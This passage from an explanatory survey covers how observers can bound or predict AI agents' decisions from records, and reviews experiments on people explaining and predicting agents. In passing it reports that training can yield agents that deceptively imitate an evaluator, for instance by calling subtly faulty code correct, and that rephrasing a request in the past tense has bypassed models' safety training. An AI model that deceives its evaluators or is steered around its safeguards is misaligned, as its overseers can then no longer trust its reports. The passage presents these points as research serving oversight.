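Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short general proof. Suppose two worlds produce identical records but have different preferred actions. A forecasting method that uses only the records must behave the same way in both, so its probabilities of being right in each add up to at most 1, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety tests, where more data from the same testing regime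 does not by itself resolve the ambiguity.

### Deriving the bounds

The preference gap of A over B is the expected success of A after the change minus that of B, both calculated in the agent's own model. The agent chooses A if the gap is positive and B if it is negative. In Model 1 the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and in Model 2 it is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. An observer who doesn't know which model the agent has can still work out the lowest gap that any grounded model allows.

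The second drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients whose pressure is already high. On A all of them recover, and on B half of them do. The record contains nothing about how the other 60% would respond at high pressure, so a grounded agent could believe anything about them. This gives a range for each treatment:

- **A** cures at least 40% of all patients, if it cures none of the unknown 60%, and at most 100%.
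- **B** cures at least 20% and at most 80%.

The gap of A over B is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is the gap in Model 2. The gap of B over A is at least 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The record still narrows the possible values a little, because without it either gap could be as low as −1.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because every grounded model ranks some alternative above it. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

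Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability after an intervention that fixes Z at z. If the agent sees nothing else about the case, and outcomes are simply good (Y = 1) or bad (Y = 0), an observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, Y = 1) − [P_d*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(z)] > 0

The first term is the worst that d could do, and the bracketed term is the best that d* could do. When the agent also sees other inputs, the formula adds denominators to allow for cases that the intervention might move into or out of the context. If the condition fails, there are always two grounded models that imply different choices, so no analysis of the same record can settle the choice without a further assumption.

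### When prediction succeeds

Suppose instead that 90% of patients on either treatment already have high blood pressure. Of all patients on A, 80% have high pressure and recover, compared with 30% on B. Again, the second drug raises everyone's pressure.

A must now cure at least 80% of patients. B cures at most the 30% already seen to recover plus the 10% whose response at high pressure is unknown. The gap of A over B is at least

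0.8 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4

Every grounded agent that wants patients to recover will therefore choose A. The observer has ruled out B without learning anything about how the agent works internally, and because there are only two treatments, the agent is also strongly predictable.

When the fixed value is equally common under both decisions, the observer can rule something out only if the difference between the two observed success rates at that value exceeds the share of cases with any other value. So if the value occurs half the time or less, the observer can never rule anything out. In the original example, only 40% of patients had high blood pressure, so no pattern of recoveries would have been enough.

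The same rule applies to the warehouse robot, if the engineer has seen it try every route. In the autumn, pallets block the aisle one day in ten. The engineer may be able to use the autumn record to forecast which route the robot will choose if the manager keeps the aisle permanently clear. But if the manager closes the aisle for good, the engineer can't rule out any route from that record alone. The blockages may have happened on busy days, when the detour was crowded too, and the robot might expect a detour on a quiet day to go differently.

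### Learning from several environments

The second theorem combines records from several environments in which an agent is grounded, where experimenters have fixed different variables. The observer takes the highest guaranteed success for d and the lowest ceiling on success for d*, which may come from different environments. If the guaranteed success for d exceeds the ceiling for d*, the observer can rule out d*.

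Suppose the new patients will all have high blood pressure and a low-salt diet, but only 30% of patients in the ordinary record have both. The observer knows nothing about how the other 70% would respond. Now suppose the AI has also learned from a trial in which everyone ate the low-salt diet and 80% had high blood pressure. The unknown share falls to 20%, and prediction becomes possible. Bellot and colleagues prove that a bound from such an experiment is always at least as tight as one from the unaltered environment.

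### Vaguely described changes

In these cases the agent and the observer know exactly what will change, but often they know only that something about a variable will change. For example, a hospital might tell its AI that blood pressure follows a different pattern in the next town, without saying what that pattern is.

The third theorem is that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. The preference gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. For example, an AI could believe that every patient would recover on A and not on B at the blood pressure they don't usually have. No record of patients at their usual pressure contradicts this. If the AI also assumes that everyone's blood pressure is reversed in the next town, it expects A to cure everybody there and B to cure nobody. Swapping A and B gives an equally grounded AI with the opposite expectation.

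Some facts about the new environment help with prediction. The fourth theorem covers an agent that knows how common each context will be after the change, but not what causes the difference. Suppose the AI learned from mostly young patients, 40% of whom had high blood pressure, and will now treat older patients, 90% of whom do. The observer wants to know what it will prescribe to patients with high blood pressure.

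On A, no patient in the record had high pressure and failed to recover, so at most the unknown 60% could fail. At least 90% − 60% = 30% of the older patients must therefore have high pressure and recover. On B, at most 20% + 60% = 80% of them can have high pressure and recover. Among the 90% who have high pressure, the gap of A over B is therefore at least (0.3 − 0.8) / 0.9, just below −0.55. The theorem's bound for B over A is −1, which is uninformative.

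The fourth theorem is weaker than the first because its bounds aren't always the best possible, so an agent may be predictable even when the theorem doesn't show it. The −1 comes from allowing A to cure 100% of the older patients with high pressure in hand, when only 90% have high pressure. Correcting for this raises the bound to about −0.89.

### What the agent believes about fairness and harm

The same approach applies to what an agent believes about the decisions it already makes. Bellot and colleagues consider a definition on which a decision is fair to someone if the expected result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The fairness gap compares the two results in the agent's model. If E is the average success the observer has seen for the person's actual group, the fifth theorem says that

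−E ≤ fairness gap ≤ 1 − E

Suppose 70% of the borrowers from one group repay their loans. A lending AI could believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have repaid had they belonged to the other group, so its fairness gap could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the repayment rate, the range includes zero, so an observer can never show from behaviour that the AI regards its decisions as unfair. The range is also always one unit wide, so the observer can't show that the AI regards them as nearly fair either.

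Bellot and colleagues also derive bounds for direct discrimination, meaning how much group membership matters when all other inputs are held fixed. Those bounds depend more on the agent's behaviour, but the range they give always includes zero too.

Harm is more tractable. On the definition they use, a decision harms a patient who would have recovered under a default decision but doesn't recover under this one. If E₀ is the success rate of the default and E that of the decision, the share of patients whom the agent believes it harms must satisfy

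max(0, E₀ − E) ≤ harm ≤ min(E₀, 1 − E)

The printed formula for the sixth theorem has E, but the paper's definition of harm requires 1 − E, so this version uses 1 − E.

In the first medical example, A cures 60% of patients and B cures 40%. If A is the default, a grounded AI that prescribes B must believe that doing so harms between 20% and 60% of patients. In both Model 1 and Model 2 it harms 40%, since types 1 and 2 recover only on A. If B is the default, prescribing A harms between 0% and 40%. An observer can therefore sometimes prove from behaviour that an agent expects its decision to do harm, but can never prove that the agent regards the decision as unfair.

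### Loosening the assumptions

Real agents learn from limited data, so their beliefs won't match the environment exactly. Bellot and colleagues allow for this with approximate grounding. In the medical example, they let the agent be wrong by up to 0.1 about the probability of any event. They drew random sets of probabilities close to the true ones and kept the lowest gap for each comparison, which was −0.55 for A over B and −0.88 for B over A.

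Random draws can miss the worst case, which here is slightly lower. The agent could believe that the share of patients who have high pressure and recover is 30% on A, instead of 40%, and 30% on B, instead of 20%. The gap is then 0.3 − (0.3 + 0.6) = −0.6. The same reasoning gives −0.9 for B over A. In the example where 90% of patients have high pressure, errors of this size reduce the guaranteed gap from 0.4 to 0.2, so the observer can still rule out B.

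An agent's goal may also differ slightly from the one the observer measures. Suppose the AI, by its own measure of health, counts at least 90% of the recovered patients with high pressure as successes. On A, 40% of patients have high pressure and recover, so at least 36% count as successes. But the observer has assumed nothing about the patients who don't recover, so the AI might count every patient on B as a success. The gap in success rates, A minus B, is therefore at least 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. For B minus A, it is at least 0.18 − 1 = −0.82.

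| What the observer assumes | A over B | B over A | A over B, when 90% have high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact beliefs, known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1 (lowest found by sampling) | −0.55 | −0.88 | – |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1 (worst case) | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| Exact beliefs, agent counts at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.28 |

The last row shows a weakness in the treatment of proxy goals. A bound of this form subtracts 1 from a number that can't exceed 1, so it can't rule anything out, however good the record is. The observer also needs an upper limit on how often the agent counts a failure as a success. If 90% of patients have high pressure and the agent does this at most 10% of the time, A gets at least 0.72 and B at most 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.46. The gap is at least 0.26, so the observer can again rule out B.

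Bounded rationality is simpler to handle. Suppose the agent reliably chooses the better option only when it is better by more than some threshold λ. To predict the choice, the observer then needs a guaranteed gap above λ instead of above zero. A gap of 0.4 is enough if λ is 0.3, but not if λ is 0.5.

Knowledge of causal structure, by contrast, tightens the bounds. If no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery within each age group, patients with naturally high pressure are a fair guide to how others of the same age would respond at high pressure. If there are no such hidden factors at all, the rates in the original record apply to everyone. A would cure 100% and B 50%, so the gap would be exactly 0.5 and the obvious forecast would be right. But the agent must also believe this about the causal structure, because if only the observer knows it, the agent could still be using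 Model 2.

### How realistic the assumptions are

On a conference poster, Bellot and colleagues write that they assume only that the agent is "competent", but competence in this sense includes a lot.

It includes choosing the action that the agent's own beliefs and goal favour, and language models don't always do this. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies agents in a small grid world described in text, where the researchers know the best action in every state, and reports a gap between the agents' estimated beliefs and their actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model that estimates both a system's preferences and its decision errors predicts new choices better than one that assumes the system pursues its intended preferences optimally, and better than one that keeps the intended preferences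 and estimates only the errors. Raising λ covers agents that overlook small advantages, but not agents that have the relevant information and fail to use it when the advantage is large.

Predicting humans raises similar problems. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, concludes that causal models of people's beliefs explain some of the variation but leave a substantial part unexplained. Bellot and colleagues also point out that developers might train an AI never to take actions of a certain kind, however useful. Such a rule could make some actions easier to predict, but the agent would no longer be maximising expected success.

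The observer must also know the agent's goal, at least approximately. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original work, notes that the relaxation for proxy goals covers only goals correlated with the measured one, not goals that match it only in training. If the observer assumes nothing about how the agent's goal relates to the measured one, the preference gap can again be anything from −1 to 1.

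The record must also include every decision in every situation. If the AI never prescribes B to patients with high blood pressure, the observer can't fill in that part of B's column. This requirement excludes an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation, unless it experimented before settling on a policy. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) lists several reasons an action might never appear: the agent can't physically perform it, the agent's policy gives it zero probability, or a software restriction blocks it. A finished product may have stopped experimenting, so logs from its training could be more useful than records of its use.

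Finally, the theorems assume that the agent's model uses the same variables the observer chose, but an agent may respond to something the observer did not record. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have bypassed the safety training of language models by simple changes of wording, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense. If an observer had recorded the topic of each request but not its tense, the theorems would have given no bound that covered this change.

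The framework also suits single decisions better than long sequences. Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important, so it is safer to apply them to a doctor's single prescription than to a robot's whole journey.

### What a bound guarantees

When the assumptions hold, a positive bound applies to every world model that fits the record, including ones nobody has thought of. It also applies to every grounded agent with the same goal, because the calculation uses the outcomes of each decision, not how often the agent chose it. For example, the bound would still hold if a hospital replaced its AI with another that had the same goal and was grounded in the same patients.

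A gap of 0.4 means that the agent expects A's cure rate to be at least 40 percentage points higher than B's, not that the observer is 40% confident in the forecast. An observer who can rule out only one decision among many still knows little about which of the others the agent will take. Ruling out a decision helps with safety only if that decision is dangerous.

A negative bound means that the record and the assumptions don't prove the obvious forecast, which may still be a good one. A doctor might find Model 2 far-fetched, because it requires every patient with naturally low blood pressure to respond to B, and only to B, once their pressure is high. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds treat all compatible models alike. They contrast this with work by Yoshua Bengio and others that assigns each theory a probability given the data. That approach could support a forecast of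 A with, say, 90% confidence, but this figure would depend partly on how plausible the observer found each theory before seeing the data.

The theorems also assume unlimited data. In the example with a guaranteed gap of 0.4, a record of ten patients per treatment would leave a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way, which is too large to guarantee any gap. With 100 patients per treatment, the margin would be about 0.12. How much data an observer needs is still partly an open question. Levine lists it as an unsolved problem for the related task of recovering an agent's causal model from its choices.

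### Testing and asking the agent

A developer who doubts that an AI is rational might prefer to test it and estimate how often it fails. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that such testing also has limits, without assuming that the system has beliefs or goals. In one of its examples, a self-driving car is tested where snow is rare and then sold to someone who lives where it is common. If snow appears in one test drive in a thousand and the developer runs 100 tests, most sets of tests will include no snow, so a car that drives safely in snow and one that always fails in it will usually have the same test results. If the buyer drives only in snow, Srivastava's bound implies that any method of estimating the failure rate has an average error of at least 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, for at least one of the two cars.

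Another option is to ask the agent what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave this out of their analysis because a language model may not do what it says it would. Friedl and colleagues examine whether training could make an agent's answers honest, meaning that the agent reports what is most probable according to its world model.

Suppose an engineer trains an agent to judge whether code is correct, and the engineer's own judgments are right on every training example. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. Both policies get a perfect score in training, but they differ on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent that learned the second policy will call that code correct even if it has detected the fault.

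Friedl and colleagues prove that this risk is general. If the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training examples, and training doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another, training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluator. The first result shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. Both results concern training that rewards only behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest trying feedback based on what happens inside the network.

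## Experiments with people who watch and predict artificial agents

The theorems on prediction concern an observer who considers every world model that fits the record. But people who watch a robot usually attribute one goal and a belief or two to it, and would struggle to list the alternatives. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how people form these descriptions. In a few experiments, they have also tested whether an explanation helps people predict what an agent will do next.

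### How people explain what a robot did

The psychologist Bertram Malle developed a scheme for classifying people's explanations of behaviour. If an act looks accidental, people name a cause, such as a wet floor that made someone drop a tray. If it looks intentional, they mostly give reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that led to the act. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, cite Malle's finding that reasons make up about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour. The rest describe where the reasons came from or what made the act possible.

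Malle and Maartje de Graaf, who studies how people interact with robots, then applied the scheme to machines. In a 2019 experiment, they collected people's explanations of human and robot behaviour and sorted them by type. People used the same kinds of explanation for both, including beliefs and desires, though at somewhat different rates. This method lets researchers see what people infer without asking them directly whether robots have minds.

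This doesn't settle whether people think a robot's beliefs are real. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that few studies have set out to investigate this. For predicting the robot's behaviour, it matters more whether people attribute beliefs that the robot acts on.

In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a humanoid robot called Pepper. In the video, a person moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while Pepper was looking away. Of the viewers, 19% explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots mostly lack such beliefs about other minds and act on simpler beliefs about their surroundings. The viewers who attributed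 this belief to Pepper were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a bargaining task. The attribution may have made them warier, or they may have been warier people to begin with.

People can also misjudge what a robot perceives. Dennett's method for attributing beliefs gives wrong results when the observer doesn't know what the agent's sensors detect. A worker who can see that the aisle is clear may expect the warehouse robot to see it too, even if tape covers its lens.

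### Explanations that people like

De Graaf and Malle proposed that robots should explain their intentional actions with reasons, citing beliefs and desires. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* tested whether people prefer such explanations.

In its first study, 54 people watched short animations of a blue car in traffic, seen from above. Half of them learned that the car was driving itself. In one of the 14 scenes, the car brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck. People wrote a plain description of each scene they saw and then answered three questions: why the car acted as it did instead of doing something else to reach its goal, how the scene influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the answers to those three questions.

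People rated answers about the car's purpose significantly higher than answers about changes to the scene. They rated an explanation higher the more it seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions, and no other feature predicted ratings as well. People mentioned mental states as often for self-driving cars as for human drivers.

Giving a purpose did not guarantee a high score. In a scene where the car turns right and stops for pedestrians, an explanation that it was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe scored 4.8, but "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. An explanation that instead named the pedestrians and the sharp bend as causes scored 4.78.

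The comparison with counterfactual answers was also a little unfair. For those answers, people had to describe changes to the scene, which isn't quite the same as giving an explanation, and some struggled to think of any. The writers knew where the car was going and the raters didn't, so an answer about its goal could give the raters new information.

Most importantly, people rated these explanations without having to predict anything from them. In an experiment that the same paper reviews, Celar and Byrne did ask for predictions, after showing people the decisions of a program that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People found counterfactual explanations, such as "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit", more satisfying than causal ones, and their predictions improved more with them. But that program followed a simple rule, and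 a counterfactual example shows roughly where its threshold lies, whereas a car's behaviour in traffic doesn't depend on a single threshold.

Montese (2026) argues in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that explanations of agents should be built around the agents' purposes. In the paper's example, another vehicle cuts in as a self-driving car is about to change lanes, and the self-driving car brakes hard. It could instead have slowed gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to yield. A good explanation would be that the car meant both to change lanes and to stay safe, thought it could do both, and put safety first once the other vehicle appeared.

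This is a plan for a doctoral thesis and includes no experiment with people. Its argument starts from the way people already explain behaviour, which is a good reason to expect them to understand such an explanation, but less reason to expect the explanation to be true of the car. Someone would have to check whether the car also puts safety first when it is running late, for example.

### Judging an agent from a few clips

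In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment where the choice of clips mattered more than saliency maps, Huber and colleagues asked people to judge agents that had different goals. One agent learned from the game's ordinary score. A second got points only for eating power pills, which let it eat the ghosts for a while. A third played for the ordinary score but lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

People saw summaries made of five short clips. For some, a program chose moments that the agent was likely to meet in ordinary play. For others, it chose moments where the agent's estimates of future reward differed most between actions, and skipped moments too similar to those already chosen. The idea is that an agent's choice between a power pill and an approaching ghost reveals much more than its choice in an empty corridor. Half of each group also saw saliency maps.

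Huber and colleagues asked people to describe each agent's strategy and choose up to three objects that mattered most to it. In a second task, people compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf. Those who saw the important moments were significantly better at choosing objects and were more satisfied. Among people who saw no saliency maps, those shown the important moments were also significantly better at choosing the stronger player. Most people didn't mention the saliency maps when justifying their answers, and one wrote that they couldn't tell whether an agent that "looked" around more was better than one that focused on a small area.

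Satisfaction and accuracy rose together in this experiment. But all participants saw some clips, so the experiment doesn't show how much the summaries improve on what people would guess without them. Participants also didn't have to predict the agent's moves. Knowing that an agent favours power pills should help people do that, but it isn't enough to predict which way the agent will turn when there is a pill to the left and a ghost to the right.

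In their longer account, Huber and colleagues review experiments that did test prediction. In two, saliency maps helped people predict an image classifier, though people were still right only about 60% of the time. In two others, on agents, there was no clear advantage. Researchers have also chosen the clips from which a program could best reconstruct the agent's policy. These clips improved people's predictions when the program generalised the way people do, but people seem to generalise differently in different settings, so the best clips to show depend on the viewer as well as the agent.

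### Predicting the next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, asked 124 people in a laboratory to describe an agent and predict its moves. The researchers built a simple strategy game so that everyone would see the agent make the same 14 decisions. People could predict any action the game allowed. One group got saliency maps, one got "reward bars", one got both and one got neither.

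Reward bars split up the agent's forecast of its own future score. An agent of this kind estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest value. The bars show how that value is made up:

Q(s, a) = sum over reward types c of Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the warehouse robot values a left turn at 7 and going straight on at 3. These totals show only that it prefers to turn left. The bars might show that going straight on scores 9 for fast delivery and −6 for collision risk, while turning left scores 8 and −1. Someone who sees the bars can guess that the robot would go straight on if the collision risk disappeared.

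Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. That group also reported a disproportionately high mental workload, and in some situations it predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. So people can describe an agent better overall and still be worse at predicting a particular action. If the experiment had collected only descriptions, the combined explanation would have looked like a success.

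In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (2020), Madumal, Miller and colleagues got clearer results with explanations in words. Their agent played a cut-down version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The researchers drew a diagram showing that supply depots and barracks allow more troops, and that troops destroy enemy units and buildings. As the agent trained, a program learned the strength of each effect.

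To answer "Why did it build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the final goals and reports the immediate effect and the goals, omitting most of the steps between them. To answer "Why not barracks?", it works out when building barracks would have been better and reports how the actual situation differs. In one example, the agent had one supply depot but would have needed three for barracks to be the better choice. The explanation given is that more depots are desirable because the agent's goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

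The 120 participants, in four equal groups, watched five clips of the agent. Three of the groups could ask for explanations. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1, and a wrong answer scored 0.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Difference from no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, short version | 10.90 | Significant |
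| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 | Not significant |
| Which variable the action is likely to increase | 8.97 | Not significant |
| None | 8.53 | – |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, the short causal explanations raised accuracy from about 53% to 68%, or from 4.2 to 5.5 correct predictions out of eight.

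Half of the test clips required people to combine explanations they had seen separately. People did only slightly worse on these, which suggests that they had learned something about how the agent plays and weren't just matching clips from memory.

People given the short causal explanations were significantly more likely than those given none to say that they had enough detail, but not that they understood the agent better. Measures of trust didn't change significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that the agent simply wasn't a trustworthy player. If the agent played poorly, people would be right not to trust it more, even if they had learned to predict it.

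The experiment doesn't show which part of the explanation helped, because the causal versions mentioned the agent's goals as well as the effects of its actions, and no group saw the goals alone. Someone also has to draw the causal diagram by hand, which was easy enough with nine variables and four actions. In StarCraft, a program using the diagram predicted the agent's next action up to 95% of the time, but the same method was right only 57% of the time for a simulated robot walking on two legs.

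### Turning logs into answers about goals

An engineer may have only logs of what an agent did, and not its estimates of reward. Intention-aware policy graphs are a method for answering questions about the agent's goals from such logs. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues developed the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen and score points by serving onion soup.

It works in five steps:

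1. Describe each logged moment by a few facts that people understand, such as what the agent is holding and whether the soup is ready. Moments with the same description count as one state.
2. Count what happened in each state. This gives P(a | s), how often the agent took action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a), how often that led to state s′. The states and the links between them form the graph.
3. Propose a desire, which consists of an action and the states in which the agent would want to take it. For example, the desire to serve soup is to use the serving counter while facing it with soup in hand.
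4. For every state, compute the chance that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire.
5. Choose a threshold C, and attribute the intention to the agent wherever this chance is at least C.

In symbols, the chance in step 4 is

I_d(s) = sum over paths from s of P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

where a_d is the desired action and each path ends in a state where the agent could take it. The program ignores paths once they become very unlikely.

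Suppose the engineer has logs of 100 trips on which the warehouse robot reached a junction with a parcel for bay 4. On 80 of them it turned left into the aisle, and on the other 20 it went to a charging point, where the logs stop. On 72 of the 80 trips through the aisle, it reached the bay and dropped the parcel. On the other eight, a pallet forced it back to the charging point.

The chance of delivery is therefore 1 at the bay, 72/80 = 0.9 in the aisle, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 at the junction. With a threshold of 0.5, the graph can answer three questions about the robot at the junction:

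- **What does it intend to do?** Deliver to bay 4, with a probability of 0.72.
- **How?** Turn left, go down the aisle and drop the parcel.
- **Why turn left?** Turning left raises the chance of delivery from 0.72 to 0.9.

The graph can't explain the trips to the charging point this way, because going there reduces the chance to zero. An engineer who notices this can propose another desire, such as keeping the battery charged, and test it on the same logs.

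Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, describe an agent in the kitchen holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. The graph gives only a 0.505 probability that the agent will serve the soup, though anyone watching would expect it to. Its partner is standing near the plates and often takes one, and the agent then tends to leave the serving to the partner. Someone who had seen only a few such moments could easily have missed this.

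### Explaining more behaviour or being right more often

Lowering the threshold C gives the engineer an answer more often, but more of the answers are wrong. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define "interpretability" as the share of time in which the agent has at least one attributed intention, and "reliability" as the average chance that it fulfils an attributed intention.

The robot's 100 trips produce 280 logged moments: 100 at the junction, 80 in the aisle, 72 at the bay and 28 at the charging point. With a threshold of 0.5, the 252 moments at the junction, aisle and bay have an attributed intention, so interpretability is 90%. Reliability is 86%. If the engineer raises the threshold to 0.8, the junction moments no longer have an attributed intention. Interpretability falls to 54% and reliability rises to 95%.

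The kitchen experiments used logs of 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. In a kitchen divided by a counter, with a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% probability. In a cramped kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving had one only about 15% of the time, because they seemed idle for most of the remaining time, but the intentions attributed to them were still very reliable.

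High reliability doesn't show that an agent is pursuing anything. An agent that chose its actions at random also scored well, because in a few states it was likely to fulfil a desire by chance. In the cramped kitchen, however, it spent less than 0.1% of its time in such states. It is therefore necessary to measure both reliability and the share of time an agent spends in these states, and a random agent is a useful comparison.

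Montese traces the problem to the way I_d(s) mixes how much the agent seems to want something with how easy it is to get. She proposes comparing it with the "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach by choosing every action with that desire in mind. At the junction this is 0.9, since a robot focused only on delivery would always turn left. The robot's actual value of 0.72 is 80% of that.

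The comparison becomes more useful under distribution shift. Suppose pallets stop the robot nine times in ten in December, but it still turns left on 80% of trips. Its chance of delivery from the junction falls to 0.08, so under the original method it no longer counts as intending to deliver. But the potential intention has also fallen, to 0.1, and the robot still achieves 80% of it because its choices haven't changed.

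A graph can also score well on interpretability and reliability but describe the agent badly. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested their graphs by using them to play as copies of the agent, choosing each action as often as the agent had in that state. In the divided kitchen, they did this for an agent trained to work with a humanlike partner. When the states left out the partner's position, the copy lost all of the roughly 108 points that the original pair averaged. When the states included it, the copy did about as well as the original. Yet interpretability and reliability were nearly the same for both descriptions, so an engineer relying on those two measures could have chosen the graph that failed to reproduce the agent's behaviour.

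Both measures come from logs, despite their names. Neither measures whether a person who reads the answers can predict the agent any better, and these experiments didn't test that. The graph also provides little information about actions the agent never took, but it does show where it has no answer. In one run, the researchers looked more closely at a long stretch without any attributed intention and found that the agent was stuck because its partner wasn't passing it a plate.

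### Guessing what a language model can do

People who use a language model rarely see a summary of its behaviour, so they judge what it is good at from some of its answers and use it accordingly. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples in which a person learned whether a respondent had answered one question correctly, then judged whether the same respondent would get another right. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. People saw only the results, without any explanation from the model.

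People expect someone who solves a hard algebra problem to manage an easy one, and they apply similar expectations to language models. Vafa and colleagues found that these judgments were regular enough for a program to predict. But a model's abilities don't always go together as a person's do. More capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes mattered more.

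A weaker model can be safer to use than a stronger one if people can tell where it will go wrong. Suppose a strong model gets 90 questions out of 100 right. Its successes impress people, who trust it with 50 of the questions. Those 50 happen to include all ten that it gets wrong, so it gets 80% of them right. A weaker model gets only 80 of the 100 right, but 18 of its 20 mistakes are on questions where people already expect it to fail. If they trust it with 50 others, including the other two it gets wrong, it gets 48 right, or 96%.

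GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones fail at different tasks, but the finding about people may last longer. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found in *Human Learning about AI* (2024) that people judge an AI system's performance on a task by how hard the task would be for a human. If the system fails at something people find easy, they conclude that it is bad overall, even when the failure is weak evidence of its other abilities. In a field experiment with a system that gave parenting advice, people trusted and used it less after answers that were no less informative than others but less like what a person might have said.

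## Experiments on beliefs and goals as predictors of language models

People who guess a language model's abilities from a few of its answers often go wrong because they expect it to fail where a person would. An observer could instead use some of the answers to infer what the model believes about a question, then predict how it will act on that belief. Smolin and Wilder tested this and found it works well for the most capable models. Other researchers have found language models betting against their own stated beliefs, though mostly with older models and by a stricter standard.

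### One number behind sixteen answers

Suppose a doctor shows a language model a patient's record and asks how likely the patient is to have kidney disease. In a second conversation, the doctor shows it the same record and asks whether to screen the patient. In a third, the doctor shows it the record again and offers it a bet that the patient has the disease. If the model acts as if it has a belief about this patient, someone who has seen two of the answers should be able to predict the third.

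Smolin and Wilder represent the belief by one hidden number for each case, z, which lies between 0 and 1. They assume that, apart from chance, the model's answers depend on the case only through z. For yes-or-no decisions, their rule is

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A program estimates α and β separately for each question. Together they determine how high z must be for "yes" to be the more likely answer, and β determines how sharply the answer switches at that point. When a question asks for a numerical probability, the model's answer is assumed to be z on average.

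These restrictions matter because a single number can store any amount of information. Without them, the first decimal place of z could record the answer to the first question, the second place the answer to the second, and so on. Such a "belief" would fit any behaviour, much like the invented worlds that give every system an interpretation. Requiring β to be positive prevents this, because a higher z must then make "yes" more likely on every question. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

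They used three kinds of cases:

- **Medicine:** whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease.
- **A social game:** whether a given player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, judging from the transcript so far.
- **Science:** which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

There were 500 cases of each kind and 16 questions about every case. Three questions asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented four decisions in three different ways:

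| Say yes if the probability is at least | Points won if the bet succeeds, against one lost if it fails | Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Chance of "yes" when z = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19 times | 97% |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times | 80% |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times | 26% |
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times | 4% |

The three versions in each row are equivalent for anyone who only wants the best average result. The last column illustrates a model that follows the instructions apart from some randomness, using log-odds of "yes" = β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of the threshold) with β = 3.

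### How well the inferred belief predicts

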